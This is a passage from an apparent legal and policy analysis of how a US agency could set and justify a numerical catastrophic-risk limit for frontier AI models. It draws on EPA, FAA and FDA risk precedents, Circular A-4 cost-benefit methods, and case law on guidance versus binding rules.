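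The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, later sued. It argued that the EPA could consider only health and therefore had to ban all emissions of a pollutant with no known safe level. The EPA argued that it could require only what technology could achieve if going further would cost far too much. Judge Robert Bork rejected both positions in the D.C. Circuit's *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), usually called the Vinyl Chloride decision. When asked at the hearing about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million, the EPA's lawyer had hurt the agency's case by saying it could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level.

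Bork required the EPA to first decide what level of risk was "acceptable" by considering only health. The EPA could then set a stricter limit to provide the ample margin, and at this stage it could consider cost and feasibility. "Safe" did not mean free of risk, as the Supreme Court had held in the Benzene case. But if the EPA could not find any acceptable level, it had to set the limit at zero.

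This decision left the EPA to decide which risks are acceptable "in the world in which we live" and let it act before anyone had established the full extent of the danger. But under a similar statute, Commerce could not simply tell AI developers to use the best safeguards available. It would have to say how much risk those safeguards left and why that risk was acceptable. Bork relied partly on Chevron when he let the EPA consider costs, so a court today would decide for itself whether the statute allows that. The agency's choice of an acceptable level would be less vulnerable in court, because Congress expressly left it to the Administrator's judgment.

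### One in 10,000 and one in a million

The EPA answered Bork in a rule on benzene emissions into outdoor air, *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (1989). The EPA first considers the person most at risk, someone who breathes the highest estimated concentration near a plant 24 hours a day for 70 years. It presumes that this person's cancer risk is acceptable if it is no higher than about 1 in 10,000, which is stricter than OSHA's 1 in 1,000. It then tries to bring as many people as possible down to a risk of about 1 in a million, taking costs into account.

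The EPA defended its figure of 1 in 10,000 as lower than many common risks and consistent with its own earlier decisions, but did not derive it from a calculation. It had surveyed the risks people already live with, found lifetime risks of early death ranging from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million, and concluded that no single factor could define an acceptable risk in every case. Commerce could do a similar survey, but it has no earlier decisions on AI risk to cite.

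The agency also refused to treat 1 in 10,000 as a rigid line. It rejected three simpler tests because it thought each left out too much: a limit of 1 in 10,000 for the most exposed person, a limit of 1 in a million for that person, and a limit of one cancer case a year across the population. Under the approach it chose, a risk below 1 in 10,000 can still be unacceptable if a pollutant reaches so many people that the expected number of cases is significant. Commerce could cite this as a precedent for looking beyond each person's risk from AI.

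For example, the EPA applied the two steps to one group of chemical plants. The most exposed person near these plants had a 2 in 100,000 risk of cancer, and the EPA expected about one case nationwide every 300 years. Further controls would have cut emissions by less than 1% and cost about $200,000 a year, so the EPA didn't require them.

The EPA also warned that it could set exact numerical goals but could not estimate actual risks with comparable confidence. This problem is more severe for the example rule, because it would ban a model with an estimated risk of 1 in 90,000 and allow one at 1 in 110,000.

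### What Congress did with the EPA's numbers

In the two decades before 1990, the EPA listed only eight hazardous air pollutants, so Congress wrote its own list and told the agency to start with technology-based standards. Section 112(f) of the amended Act then requires a review of the remaining risk within eight years. The EPA must issue further standards if the most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk is one in a million or higher. Congress also preserved the EPA's 1989 interpretation, citing the Federal Register page where it appeared.

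In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (D.C. Circuit, 2008), the NRDC argued that the new section capped risk at one in a million. It challenged the EPA's decision to keep the existing standards for 238 facilities that made or used synthetic chemicals, where the EPA had found that nobody nearby faced a risk above 1 in 10,000. The court upheld the decision because a risk above one in a million requires the EPA to conduct another rulemaking, but the resulting standard only has to provide an ample margin of safety. Congress had chosen the House's more flexible version over a Senate-passed bill with a fixed limit for carcinogens.

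Elsewhere in section 112, the same figure is a strict condition. The EPA may remove a category of carcinogen-emitting facilities from regulation only if no facility in the category exposes anyone to a lifetime cancer risk greater than one in a million. So even a number written into a statute can be a trigger, a goal or a strict condition, depending on the surrounding text.

The EPA now questions whether it may apply these numbers to the same industry more than once. In 2006 it found the remaining risk acceptable at plants that sterilize medical equipment with ethylene oxide, a carcinogenic gas. In 2016 it concluded that the gas was more dangerous than it had thought, and in 2024 it reviewed the risk again and tightened the limits. EPA's *National Emission Standards for Hazardous Air Pollutants* (2026), proposed in March, would cancel the risk-based limits because the agency now believes Congress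 authorized only one such review.

The EPA's proposal relies on *Loper Bright*'s principle that a statute has a single best meaning. Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Ethylene Oxide Quick Take* (2026) explains that the EPA contrasts the one-time risk review with the technology review, which Congress told it to repeat at least every eight years. Earthjustice's *Comments on EPA's Proposal to Repeal Public Health Regulations for Ethylene Oxide* argues that the Act's wording, structure and purpose all support further risk reviews. The EPA has dropped a second risk review from its final rule for another industry and used the technology review instead. It does not seem to have finished the sterilizer rule by early December.

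The EPA has a reasonable textual argument, but its reading could leave a risk finding in place after the science behind it has changed. That would be a serious problem for AI, because an estimate of a model's danger could be out of date within months.

### Aircraft and rockets

Congress told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to set minimum standards for aircraft "in the interest of safety". The FAA's rule for large airplanes says that a catastrophic system failure must be "extremely improbable", without giving a number. In its guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the FAA interprets those words as a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour. The guidance gives manufacturers an acceptable way to comply with the rule, though "not the only means".

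The International Federation of Airworthiness explains how regulators derive the figure. They start from a target of less than one accident per 10 million flight hours from all of an aircraft's systems combined. They then assume that a large aircraft has about 100 potential failures that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the target equally among these failures gives a limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each.

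Commerce could adopt this method more easily than the number. To limit the total risk from 20 frontier models to 1 in 100,000 a year, it could allow each model a risk of 1 in 2 million, rather than the 1 in 100,000 that the example rule allows each.

The FAA does not rely on probability alone. In *AC 25.1309-1A* (1988), an earlier version of its guidance, it told engineers to assume that any single component could fail during a flight, however unlikely, and to design the aircraft to land safely anyway. The agency's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) has since standardized the criteria for assessing system safety. An AI rule could similarly require that no single safeguard failure be enough to cause a catastrophe. A developer could show this without estimating a yearly probability.

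The FAA also licenses commercial rocket launches, under a statute that lets it impose requirements "necessary to protect the public health and safety". It put the number in the licensing rules themselves, which it adopted in 2020. A launch may not create more than 0.0001 expected casualties among the general public, counting serious injuries as well as deaths. At that limit, 200 launches a year would cause an average of one casualty every 50 years. A separate limit caps each person's chance of becoming a casualty at 1 in a million per launch.

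These rules also consider severity separately. If a plausible failure would cause too many casualties on average, the operator generally needs a system that can end the flight, or a rocket with a proven record, even if failure is unlikely. This requirement is a better precedent for AI than the casualty limit, because people worry about AI catastrophes largely for their size.

### A President's limits on nuclear launches

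In August 2019 President Trump issued a memorandum on launching spacecraft that carry nuclear systems, such as the plutonium power sources in some NASA probes. It sorted launches into three tiers, partly by the amount and type of nuclear material. A launch also went into the top tier if there was at least a 1 in a million chance that an accident would expose any member of the public to more than 25 rem of radiation, about 40 times what an average American receives in a year.

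A launch that reached the top tier could still go ahead, but only with approval from the White House. The head of the agency sponsoring a government mission could approve launches in the two lower tiers. The number therefore determined who had to take responsibility for the risk.

President Trump could do this without a new statute because most of these missions belonged to the government, and he was telling his own officials how to decide. For commercial launches, the memorandum relied on the Transportation Department's existing licensing power. A President could similarly order agencies to get White House approval before using an AI model whose risk exceeded a certain level, but the order would not give Commerce new power over a private company's release of a model.

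### A law with no room for a number

Congress sometimes forbids an agency to accept any risk. The Delaney Clause, which Congress added to the food and drug law in 1958, bars treating a food additive as safe "if it is found to induce cancer" in people or animals. A similar clause covers color additives.

In the 1980s the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried to approve two cosmetic dyes that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. It estimated a lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 9 million from one and 1 in 19 billion from the other, and argued that the law must contain an exception for trivial risks. In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), decided three months after the Vinyl Chloride case, the D.C. Circuit accepted that the risks were tiny but held that Congress had banned such dyes without exception.

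In *Les v. Reilly* (1992), a different appeals court reached the same result for pesticide residues in processed food. Congress removed those residues from the clause in 1996 and replaced the ban with a standard of "reasonable certainty that no harm will result". The clause still applies to additives. In January 2025 the FDA withdrew its approval of Red No. 3, a food dye that caused cancer in male rats, even though it said that the mechanism behind those cancers does not occur in humans.

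A law that banned any AI model "found capable of causing mass death" would work similarly. Commerce could not adopt the example rule under that law, because a 1 in 100,000 limit allows some risk. The ban would also cover more models as testing improved, since better tests might find dangerous abilities in models that had seemed harmless.

### The levels compared

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also has numerical safety goals for reactors, but they are in a policy statement. The other levels are these:

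| Agency and hazard | Governing words | Level | What it measures | Where the number is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA, air pollutants | "ample margin of safety" | About 1 in 10,000, as a presumption | Most exposed person's cancer risk over 70 years | Explanation of a 1989 rule, which Congress preserved |
| EPA, air pollutants | Further standards required unless risk is "less than one in one million" | 1 in a million, as a trigger | Most exposed person's lifetime cancer risk | Statute |
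| FAA, large airplanes | "in the interest of safety" | About 1 in a billion | Chance of each catastrophic failure per flight hour | Guidance |
| FAA, rocket launches | "necessary to protect the public health and safety" | 0.0001 casualties | Expected casualties among the public per launch | Rule |
| White House, nuclear launches | No statutory standard | 1 in a million, as a trigger | Chance of an accident exposing anyone to over 25 rem | Presidential memorandum |
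| FDA, food additives | "found to induce cancer" | None allowed | Any cancer in people or animals | Statute |

### Why Commerce cannot copy a level

The EPA's main figure limits the risk to an individual, while the FAA's casualty limit covers the total risk to the public. Like OSHA's reference point, the EPA's figure can permit many expected deaths when a hazard threatens the whole country, because it limits only each person's risk.

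The units of time also differ. A model that ran continuously for a year with a one in a billion chance of catastrophe per hour would have a yearly risk of about 1 in 114,000. This matches the example rule's limit only by coincidence, so it doesn't support that limit. An hour of flight exposes one aircraft to an accident that might kill a few hundred people, whereas a popular model runs as thousands of copies at once. If each copy had that hourly risk independently, a thousand copies would have a total risk of about 1 in 115 a year.

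The biggest difference is in the evidence. Nobody can test an aircraft for a billion hours, but engineers can measure how often its parts fail and calculate the rest. If each of two independent systems fails once in 100,000 hours, the chance of both failing in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion. This calculation is harder for AI safeguards, because one attack may defeat several of them and attackers keep looking for new methods.

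Even for aircraft, the calculation depends on judgment. Boeing rated a malfunction of the 737 MAX's new flight-control software as less than catastrophic, so the one-in-a-billion standard did not apply to it. Two crashes then killed 346 people. An AI developer would have to make similar judgments about disasters that have never happened.

### Two conversions

Comparing the EPA's levels with the example rule's limit requires several assumptions. Suppose that a catastrophe would kill exactly a million of 340 million Americans, that everyone is equally likely to be among those killed, that the yearly probability stays the same for 70 years, and that a death counts the same as a case of cancer. The EPA's upper mark, a lifetime risk of 1 in 10,000, then corresponds to a catastrophe with a probability of about 1 in 2,100 a year, and its goal of 1 in a million to about 1 in 210,000 a year. The example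 rule's limit falls between the two, much closer to the stricter one.

The launch limit leads to a very different number. If a model's release counts as one launch, its first year of use as the flight, and every casualty as a death, the limit allows 0.0001 expected deaths in that year. If the model can harm people only by causing a catastrophe that kills a million, the chance of catastrophe could be no higher than 1 in 10 billion a year.

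The two results differ by a factor of nearly 5 million, so an official could find a respectable precedent for almost any limit. The looser one, a 1 in 2,100 chance each year, would mean almost 500 expected deaths annually, which would weigh against accepting the risk under the EPA's own approach. The stricter one, 1 in 10 billion, would probably ban every frontier model, because no developer could show compliance.

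Commerce could defend 1 in 100,000 as a level between these precedents, but the figure would be easier to defend if Commerce followed the EPA and treated it as a presumption. Commerce could then reject a model with an estimated risk below the limit if the evidence was poor, or accept one slightly above the limit if the estimate was deliberately cautious.

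## Weighing costs and benefits under Circular A-4

After choosing a limit of 1 in 100,000, Commerce would have to show the White House that the limit was worth its cost. Agencies do this with methods that economists developed for hazards that kill some people every year, such as car crashes and air pollution. These methods work fairly well for a small chance of a million deaths, but they are much less reliable for a catastrophe that might kill everyone.

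### Review before publication

President Clinton's Executive Order 12866 has required agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson explains in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. An agency sends each significant draft to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which normally has up to 90 days to review it. A draft is significant if it is likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, or if it raises new legal or policy issues. President Biden doubled the dollar threshold by executive order in 2023, and President Trump restored the lower figure by revoking that order, a step that the Economic Policy Institute's *Rescind EO 14094 Modernizing Regulatory Review* criticizes.

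OIRA can return a draft rule if the analysis is poor, as its head, Graham, reminded senior officials in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis* (2004). An agency whose leader answers to the President will rarely publish a rule that OIRA has refused to clear. A rule's benefits don't have to exceed its costs in dollars. Executive Order 12866 calls for a "reasoned determination" that the benefits "justify" the costs, and it recognizes that some effects are hard to quantify.

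Until 2025, independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not have to submit their rules to OIRA for review. In February of that year, President Trump extended the requirement to them in Executive Order 14215, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy. If Congress let an independent commission set an AI risk limit, the White House would therefore still review it, unless Congress wrote an exemption or a later President withdrew the order.

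The White House's *Executive Order 14192* (2025) also requires an agency that proposes a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones to repeal, and the savings must offset the new costs. If the example rule cost $2 billion a year, Commerce would have to find $2 billion a year in savings elsewhere. The order exempts regulations issued for a national security function, so Commerce would surely try to describe the rule that way. Even a document that recommended a risk limit could count as a regulation, because the order covers guidance and policy statements.

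Repealing a limit would be quicker than adopting one. An October 2025 memo cut OIRA's review of deregulatory actions to 28 days, and to 14 days for repeals of rules that the administration considers plainly unlawful. Shapiro objects in *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that this leaves OIRA practically no time to consider the consequences.

### What the analysis contains

Circular A-4 asks an agency to explain why the government needs to act, describe what would happen without the rule, compare alternatives, and put a money value on as many of the effects as it can.

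Commerce would find it difficult even to describe what would happen without the example rule. Developers already hold some models back, as OpenAI did when it paused part of its internal work on Astra. If a developer would have withheld a dangerous model anyway, Commerce could not count the avoided deaths as a benefit of its rule, or the lost sales as a cost. Commerce would also have to compare the rule with looser and tighter limits, and probably with a capability threshold or a duty to report test results.

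A rule with effects above $1 billion a year also needs a formal analysis of uncertainty, which means estimating the probability of different outcomes. Commerce could survey experts and combine their answers in a simulation, but the result might depend almost entirely on how it averaged them. Suppose nine experts put the yearly chance of a million deaths at 1 in a million, and a tenth puts it at 1 in 100. The median is 1 in a million and the mean is about 1 in 1,000. Expected benefits depend on the mean, so that one expert's estimate would account for nearly all of them. Commerce could not discard the estimate just for being an outlier, since the other nine experts might be wrong.

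OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) told agencies not to leave out an effect simply because it was highly uncertain, but advised particular care with highly speculative effects. This advice is sensible, but it does not explain how Commerce should choose among experts who disagree.

### Two versions of the Circular

OMB issued Circular A-4 in September 2003 after public comment and outside peer review, according to the cover memo, Bolten's *OMB Circular No. A-4, "Regulatory Analysis"* (2003). OMB replaced that version in November 2023. On January 31, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke the new version and reinstate the old one, and OMB did so in February, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. The 2003 version still appears to be in force in December 2026. White House cost-benefit requirements remain contested, and The Hamilton Project's *Reforming regulation* (2026)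 announced an October debate on a proposal to end them for tax and benefit rules.

EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* reports an argument that the revocation conflicted with the Regulatory Right-to-Know Act, which requires OMB to issue such guidelines and have outsiders review them. OMB had asked eight peer reviewers, including Cordes (2026), to examine the 2023 draft. But the 2003 version also went through peer review, so the argument seems stronger as a complaint about a hasty change than as a reason to think no valid guidelines exist.

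The versions differ most on the questions that matter for rare disasters:

| | 2003 version, now in force | 2023 version, revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Discount rate | 3% and 7% | 2% for the first 30 years, then gradually lower |
| Effects on later generations | Optional extra estimate at a lower rate | Declining rates built into the default |
| Attitude to risk | Assume neutrality in general, and explain any departure | Account for risk aversion where it matters |
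| Catastrophic risk | No separate treatment | A reason to discount the far future, but also to value protection against bad outcomes more highly |

A risk-neutral agency treats ten certain deaths as equivalent to a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths. Most people are averse to large losses, so they pay more for insurance than they expect to get back in claims on average. In 2023 OMB suggested that agencies convert an uncertain loss into its certainty equivalent, the definite loss that people would consider equally bad. Equitable Growth's *Circular A–4 Comment Letter* (2023) had supported this method because it accounts for the value of avoiding the worst outcomes.

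OMB's formula for the conversion assumes that each extra dollar matters less to a person as income rises. With its default setting, the formula values a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing half one's income at about 1.6 times the expected loss. For a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 90%, the multiple is about 4.2. The formula can't usefully value a chance of losing everything, because it treats any such chance as being as bad as certain ruin. It could therefore have helped Commerce value an AI disaster that severely damaged the economy, but not one that destroyed it completely.

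MIT CEEPR (2023), an energy and environmental policy center, criticized the 2023 draft for neglecting dangers that affect a whole society at once. OMB partly addressed this in the final version, stating that measures that help most when everything else is going badly, such as pandemic preparation, deserve the equivalent of a lower discount rate. There would have been a good case for treating a limit on catastrophic AI risk the same way.

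The 2023 version also mentioned catastrophe as a reason to discount distant benefits, presumably because people may not survive to receive them. This could produce a strange result for a rule on AI risk, because a higher chance of disaster would reduce the weight given to the future the rule was meant to protect. An agency could avoid this by counting the improved chance of survival as one of the rule's benefits.

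The 2003 and 2023 versions also treat delay differently. In 2003 OMB told agencies that waiting can be valuable because they may learn more before companies incur compliance costs they cannot recover, but that agencies should also consider any harm from the delay. In 2023 it gave more attention to irreversible harms, which can make waiting especially harmful. Commerce could argue under the 2003 version that the risk of irreversible harm weighs against waiting, but it would have to justify a conclusion that the 2023 version came close to stating.

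### The example rule in dollars

Agencies measure the benefit of saving lives with the value of a statistical life (VSL). Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $130 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent an average of one death, so the VSL is $13 million. The VSL is not a price for any particular person's life. The government has no single figure for all agencies, but the Department of Transportation's recent figures have been slightly above $13 million.

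At that value, a million deaths amount to a loss of $13 trillion. If a model would otherwise have a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing them, cutting the chance to 1 in 100,000 is worth about $12.9 billion a year. At a cost of $2 billion a year, the example rule would easily pass a cost-benefit test, even without counting injuries, property damage and economic disruption.

But almost all of the benefit comes from the first part of the reduction:

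| Highest yearly chance allowed | Yearly benefit, starting from 1 in 1,000 | Benefit added by the last tightening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $11.7 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $12.9 billion | $1.2 billion |
| 1 in 1 million | $13.0 billion | $0.1 billion |

OMB expects agencies to compare successively stricter alternatives and look for the one with the greatest net benefit. If tightening the limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 cost an extra $2 billion a year, the looser limit would have the greater net benefit on these figures. A developer might therefore successfully challenge Commerce's chosen limit during OIRA's review, even if it could not deny that some limit was worthwhile.

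OIRA might also give Commerce little credit for preventing deaths. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* criticizes the EPA for no longer putting a money value on the health effects of some of its rules. The EPA's analysis gave figures for businesses' costs and savings but none for the early deaths that a weaker rule might allow. If the EPA won't put a value on deaths from pollution, which scientists have studied for decades, OIRA may be unwilling to accept a $12.9 billion benefit based on an AI catastrophe that has never happened.

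### Losses in the future

Agencies discount later effects partly because people prefer benefits sooner, and partly because an extra dollar will probably matter less to richer future generations. The choice of discount rate has a large effect over long periods. A $13 trillion loss 50 years away is valued today at about $4.8 trillion at 2%, $3.0 trillion at 3% and $0.44 trillion at 7%.

The higher discount rate in the 2003 version reflects the average return on private investment, and the lower rate reflects how people trade present consumption for future consumption. OMB's draft revision proposed 1.7%, based on government borrowing costs, and the final version used 2%. *OIRA Issues Final Revisions to Circular A-4 to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2023) describes the change from the two older rates.

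At a 7% discount rate, a million deaths 200 years from now would count as about $17 million today, little more than the value of one statistical life. Few people would accept that conclusion. The 2003 version lets an agency add an estimate at a lower rate when a rule would have large effects on later generations. An agency can also assume that the VSL will rise with incomes, which offsets some of the discounting.

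Discounting matters much less for the example rule than these figures suggest. Each year the rule would impose a cost and remove that year's risk, so its costs and benefits would fall in the same year. The discount rate would matter more if Commerce made developers spend money now to prevent a disaster decades later.

### When everyone might die

The value of a statistical life (VSL) comes from what people will give up to avoid small risks to themselves, and OMB warned in 2003 that such values do not apply to very large changes in an individual's risk. Someone who would pay $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death does not have $6.5 million to avoid a 50% chance. The same problem arises if the deaths of all 340 million Americans are valued at $13 trillion per million. The total would be $4.4 quadrillion, which nobody could pay because it is more than 20 times the combined wealth of American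 households.

The value of a statistical life (VSL) is hard to apply when each person's risk of death is large, regardless of how many people would die. If an AI model had a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing every American, each person's risk would be small enough for the VSL to measure. They could afford $130 each, or about $44 billion in total, to remove it. So the VSL can meaningfully value a small chance of extinction, but not extinction itself.

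The $44 billion probably leaves out a lot. When people decide how much to pay for a safer car, they mostly consider their own death and perhaps their family's. They are not asked to imagine that everyone they know will die on the same day, or that nobody will be born afterward.

In *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004), Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, a deliberately low figure equal to about $100,000 for each person then alive. At that value, a physics experiment with a 1 in 10 million yearly chance of destroying the world would still have an expected loss of $60 million a year. His method shows that a tiny chance of extinction can matter even when extinction is assigned a finite cost. But the $600 trillion figure is a judgment, and an agency that chose a different one could reach a different result.

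Elliott Thornley and Carl Shulman stay closer to ordinary government practice in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* (2023). They argue that the United States could justify spending about $400 billion to reduce the risk of existential catastrophe over a decade by 0.1 percentage points, counting only people alive today. With a VSL of $13 million, that reduction would be worth about $4.4 trillion if the catastrophe would kill every American, or about 11 times the cost before discounting. They avoid relying on the value of future generations because that argument could require extreme sacrifices from people today that voters would not accept. Their case is weakest on whether $400 billion could buy such a reduction.

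The economist Charles Jones considers larger risks in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). Standard values of a statistical life imply that people would give up more than a year's average economic output per person to avoid a 1% chance of death. Jones compares AI with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In many of the cases he models, it is worth spending at least 1% of output each year to reduce the danger from AI, which would be over $300 billion a year in the United States. His result also depends on how well the spending reduces the risk.

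Cass Sunstein, who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, is more concerned about cases where nobody can supply a probability. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he argues that it can then make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Commerce would then not have to decide between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million before restricting a model that might kill everyone. Sunstein does not recommend this approach for every frightening possibility, because precautions can be very expensive or create their own dangers. Like Powell's opinion in the Benzene case, his argument fits the example rule poorly, because the rule depends on estimated probabilities.

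Thornley and Shulman's approach would probably be the easiest of these to present to OIRA, because it uses a value that agencies already accept and requires no special theory of extinction.

### The benefits a limit would give up

The strongest economic objection to the example rule is that people would lose the benefits of useful models that arrived late or never. The $2 billion figure might cover testing and paperwork but not delayed medicines or slower growth. The rule's benefit of $12.9 billion a year is only about 0.04% of US economic output. If the rule reduced growth by 0.04 percentage points for one year and the economy never caught up, the lost output would cancel the benefit that year and every year after.

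*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) models this trade-off. Suppose AI raised incomes by 10% a year but carried a 1% yearly chance of ending humanity. If people valued each doubling of income equally, the best choice in the model would be to use AI for about 40 years, which would raise incomes about 55-fold but carry about a one in three chance that nobody survived. If the value of extra income fell faster as people got richer, the best choice would be to stop within a few years or never to start. The case for accepting risk is stronger if AI also helps people live much longer, because longer lives can make up for some chance of an early death in a way that extra consumption cannot.

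These results should make an official cautious about claiming that economics clearly favors or opposes a limit. A small change in how Jones's model values income turns a one in three chance of extinction from acceptable to unacceptable. The choice in Jones's model is also starker than the one Commerce would face. The example rule would forbid the release of particular AI models until developers reduced the risk, so the country might lose only a few months of an AI model's benefits. If an AI model would have produced $20 billion of benefits a year, a three-month delay would cost about $5 billion. A developer would reply that Commerce could not assume a short delay unless somebody knew how to bring the estimated risk below 1 in 100,000.

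### Break-even analysis

An agency that cannot estimate a rule's benefits can calculate how large they would have to be to equal the rule's cost. At $2 billion a year, the example rule would break even if it eliminated an annual chance of about 1 in 6,500 that a million people would die. At $20 billion a year, it would have to eliminate a chance of about 1 in 650. OMB recommended this method in 2003 for rules with important effects that agencies cannot quantify.

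Agencies needed break-even analysis after September 11, 2001, when they began writing security rules against attacks whose likelihood nobody knew. OMB's *Draft Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulation* (2003) asked the public how to improve the analysis of homeland security regulations. By the end of the decade, several agencies had used the value of a statistical life (VSL) to calculate when a rule's health benefits would equal its costs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize "Statistical Lives" Expected to Be Saved By Regulations* (2010).

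In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2008), Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette analyzed a security rule that required travelers entering by land from Canada or Mexico to carry a passport or similar document. They used a model built for insurance companies, which put the expected loss from terrorism in the United States at between $2.7 billion and $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued casualties. The rule's benefits would equal its costs if it reduced that loss by 7% to 13%. If the true risk was half as large, the rule would have to reduce it by twice the percentage. Officials could then ask security experts whether document checks were likely to be that effective, which is easier to answer than how many attacks the checks would stop.

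Commerce could ask AI experts a similar question, but it has no comparable model of the total risk. Break-even analysis also doesn't show whether a rule achieves the required risk reduction. A reduction of 1 in 6,500 is plausible if the existing risk is 1 in 1,000 but impossible if it is 1 in 10,000, because a rule cannot remove more risk than exists.

The method is also easy to abuse, because an agency could make almost any rule look worthwhile by assuming a large enough disaster. If Commerce assumed that a catastrophe would kill all Americans instead of a million, the same $2 billion rule would break even by removing only about a 1 in 2.2 million chance of catastrophe. To be convincing, Commerce would need evidence for how a model could cause the assumed number of deaths and how the rule would interrupt that process.

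### When the law requires an agency to consider cost

Neither Executive Order 12866 nor Executive Order 14192 creates rights that a private party can enforce in court. A developer therefore could not overturn the example rule just because it failed White House review or because Commerce had ignored Circular A-4, and a safety group could not use the orders to force OIRA to approve the rule. But if Commerce relied on its cost-benefit analysis to justify the limit, a serious error in that analysis could make the rule legally unreasonable.

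The statute determines whether Commerce must consider cost. Neither the air quality law in *Whitman* nor the workplace law in the Cotton Dust case required the agency to balance costs against benefits. Courts still expect sound evidence under such health-based statutes, as the National Academies point out, so an agency that need not weigh costs against benefits is not free to choose any limit it likes.

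*Michigan v. EPA* (2015) concerned a broader phrase. Congress had told the EPA to regulate power plants' hazardous emissions if it found regulation "appropriate and necessary". The agency decided it could make this finding without considering cost, although it planned to consider cost later when it set the limits. It estimated that the rule would cost $9.6 billion a year, and that the benefits it could measure from reducing the hazardous pollutants themselves would be $4 million to $6 million a year.

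The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 against the EPA. Justice Scalia wrote that "appropriate" naturally includes some attention to cost, and that a regulation is not appropriate if it does significantly more harm than good. He did not require the agency to conduct a formal cost-benefit analysis or assign a dollar value to every effect. Justice Kagan, dissenting, agreed that the EPA had to consider cost at some point, but thought it was enough to do so while setting the limits.

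The EPA had also predicted $37 billion to $90 billion a year in other benefits, mostly because the same equipment would reduce ordinary soot. The Court did not decide whether those benefits could count. This question could matter for AI, because safeguards against a catastrophic cyberattack might also prevent many ordinary ones. Commerce could measure those smaller attacks much more easily than the catastrophe, and preventing them might be its best evidence that the rule was worth the money.

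Because Title I of the Defense Production Act uses similar words, a court would very likely require Commerce to consider cost before using it for the example rule. Under *Michigan*, Commerce would have to acknowledge what the country would lose by waiting for a model and explain why reducing the chance of a million deaths was worth that loss. It would not have to prove that the benefits were exactly $12.9 billion.

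## Guidance, policy statement or binding rule

Once Commerce had chosen a limit and weighed its costs, it would have to decide what kind of document should contain the limit. The example rule forbids the release of certain models, so it has to be a legislative rule, which requires statutory authority and usually public comment. If Commerce lacked that authority or wanted to move faster, it could publish the same limit as advice, but courts would then check whether the advice was really a binding rule.

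### What the lighter forms can do

Like policy statements, interpretive rules are exempt from notice and comment under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). An interpretive rule explains what an agency thinks an existing law means. If Congress had banned models that pose an "unreasonable risk", Commerce would be issuing an interpretive rule if it announced that "model" included modified copies, and a policy statement if it announced that it would give priority to investigating models with an estimated risk above 1 in 100,000.

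An agency can also change its advice without seeking public comment, as the Supreme Court unanimously held in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The Labor Department had done so in 2010, reversing its 2006 advice that mortgage-loan officers generally had no right to overtime pay. But the Court also stressed that such advice, known as an interpretive rule, lacks the force of law. Since the end of Chevron deference, judges give interpretive rules only as much weight as their reasoning justifies.

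### How courts tell advice from a rule

The oldest of the main tests comes from *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. Federal Power Commission* (1974). During a natural gas shortage, the Commission published the order in which it thought pipelines should cut off their customers. The D.C. Circuit accepted this as a policy statement because the Commission would still have to defend its priorities in each later case, as if it had never published them. By contrast, an agency enforcing a legislative rule only has to show that a company broke it.

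*American Mining Congress v. Mine Safety and Health Administration* (1993) provides a test for interpretive rules. Mine operators already had to report any diagnosed lung disease, and the agency told them that an X-ray above a certain rating counted as a diagnosis. The court asked four questions:

- Without the new document, would the agency lack an adequate legal basis for enforcement?
- Did the agency publish the document in the Code of Federal Regulations?
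- Did the agency expressly invoke its power to make law?
- Does the document effectively amend an earlier legislative rule?

Answering yes to any of these questions indicated a legislative rule, though judges have since given the second question little weight. The mining agency won because the duty to report already existed.

Courts also consider how officials treat a document when deciding whether it is binding. In *Appalachian Power Co. v. EPA* (2000), the D.C. Circuit struck down EPA guidance on how closely states should make factories monitor their emissions, even though the guidance included a disclaimer that it bound nobody. The court found it binding "for all practical purposes" because EPA officials treated it as controlling and led states to believe that the agency would reject permits that didn't follow it.

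The same court was more lenient in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014). The EPA had recommended limits on the saltiness of streams near Appalachian coal mines, for states to consider when they wrote permits. Brett Kavanaugh, then a judge on that court, wrote that the most important factor was the document's actual legal effect, and that states and companies were legally free to ignore the recommendations. Commerce would cite this decision, but it is hard to reconcile with the earlier one, since a mining company would surely have expected trouble if it ignored the EPA's advice.

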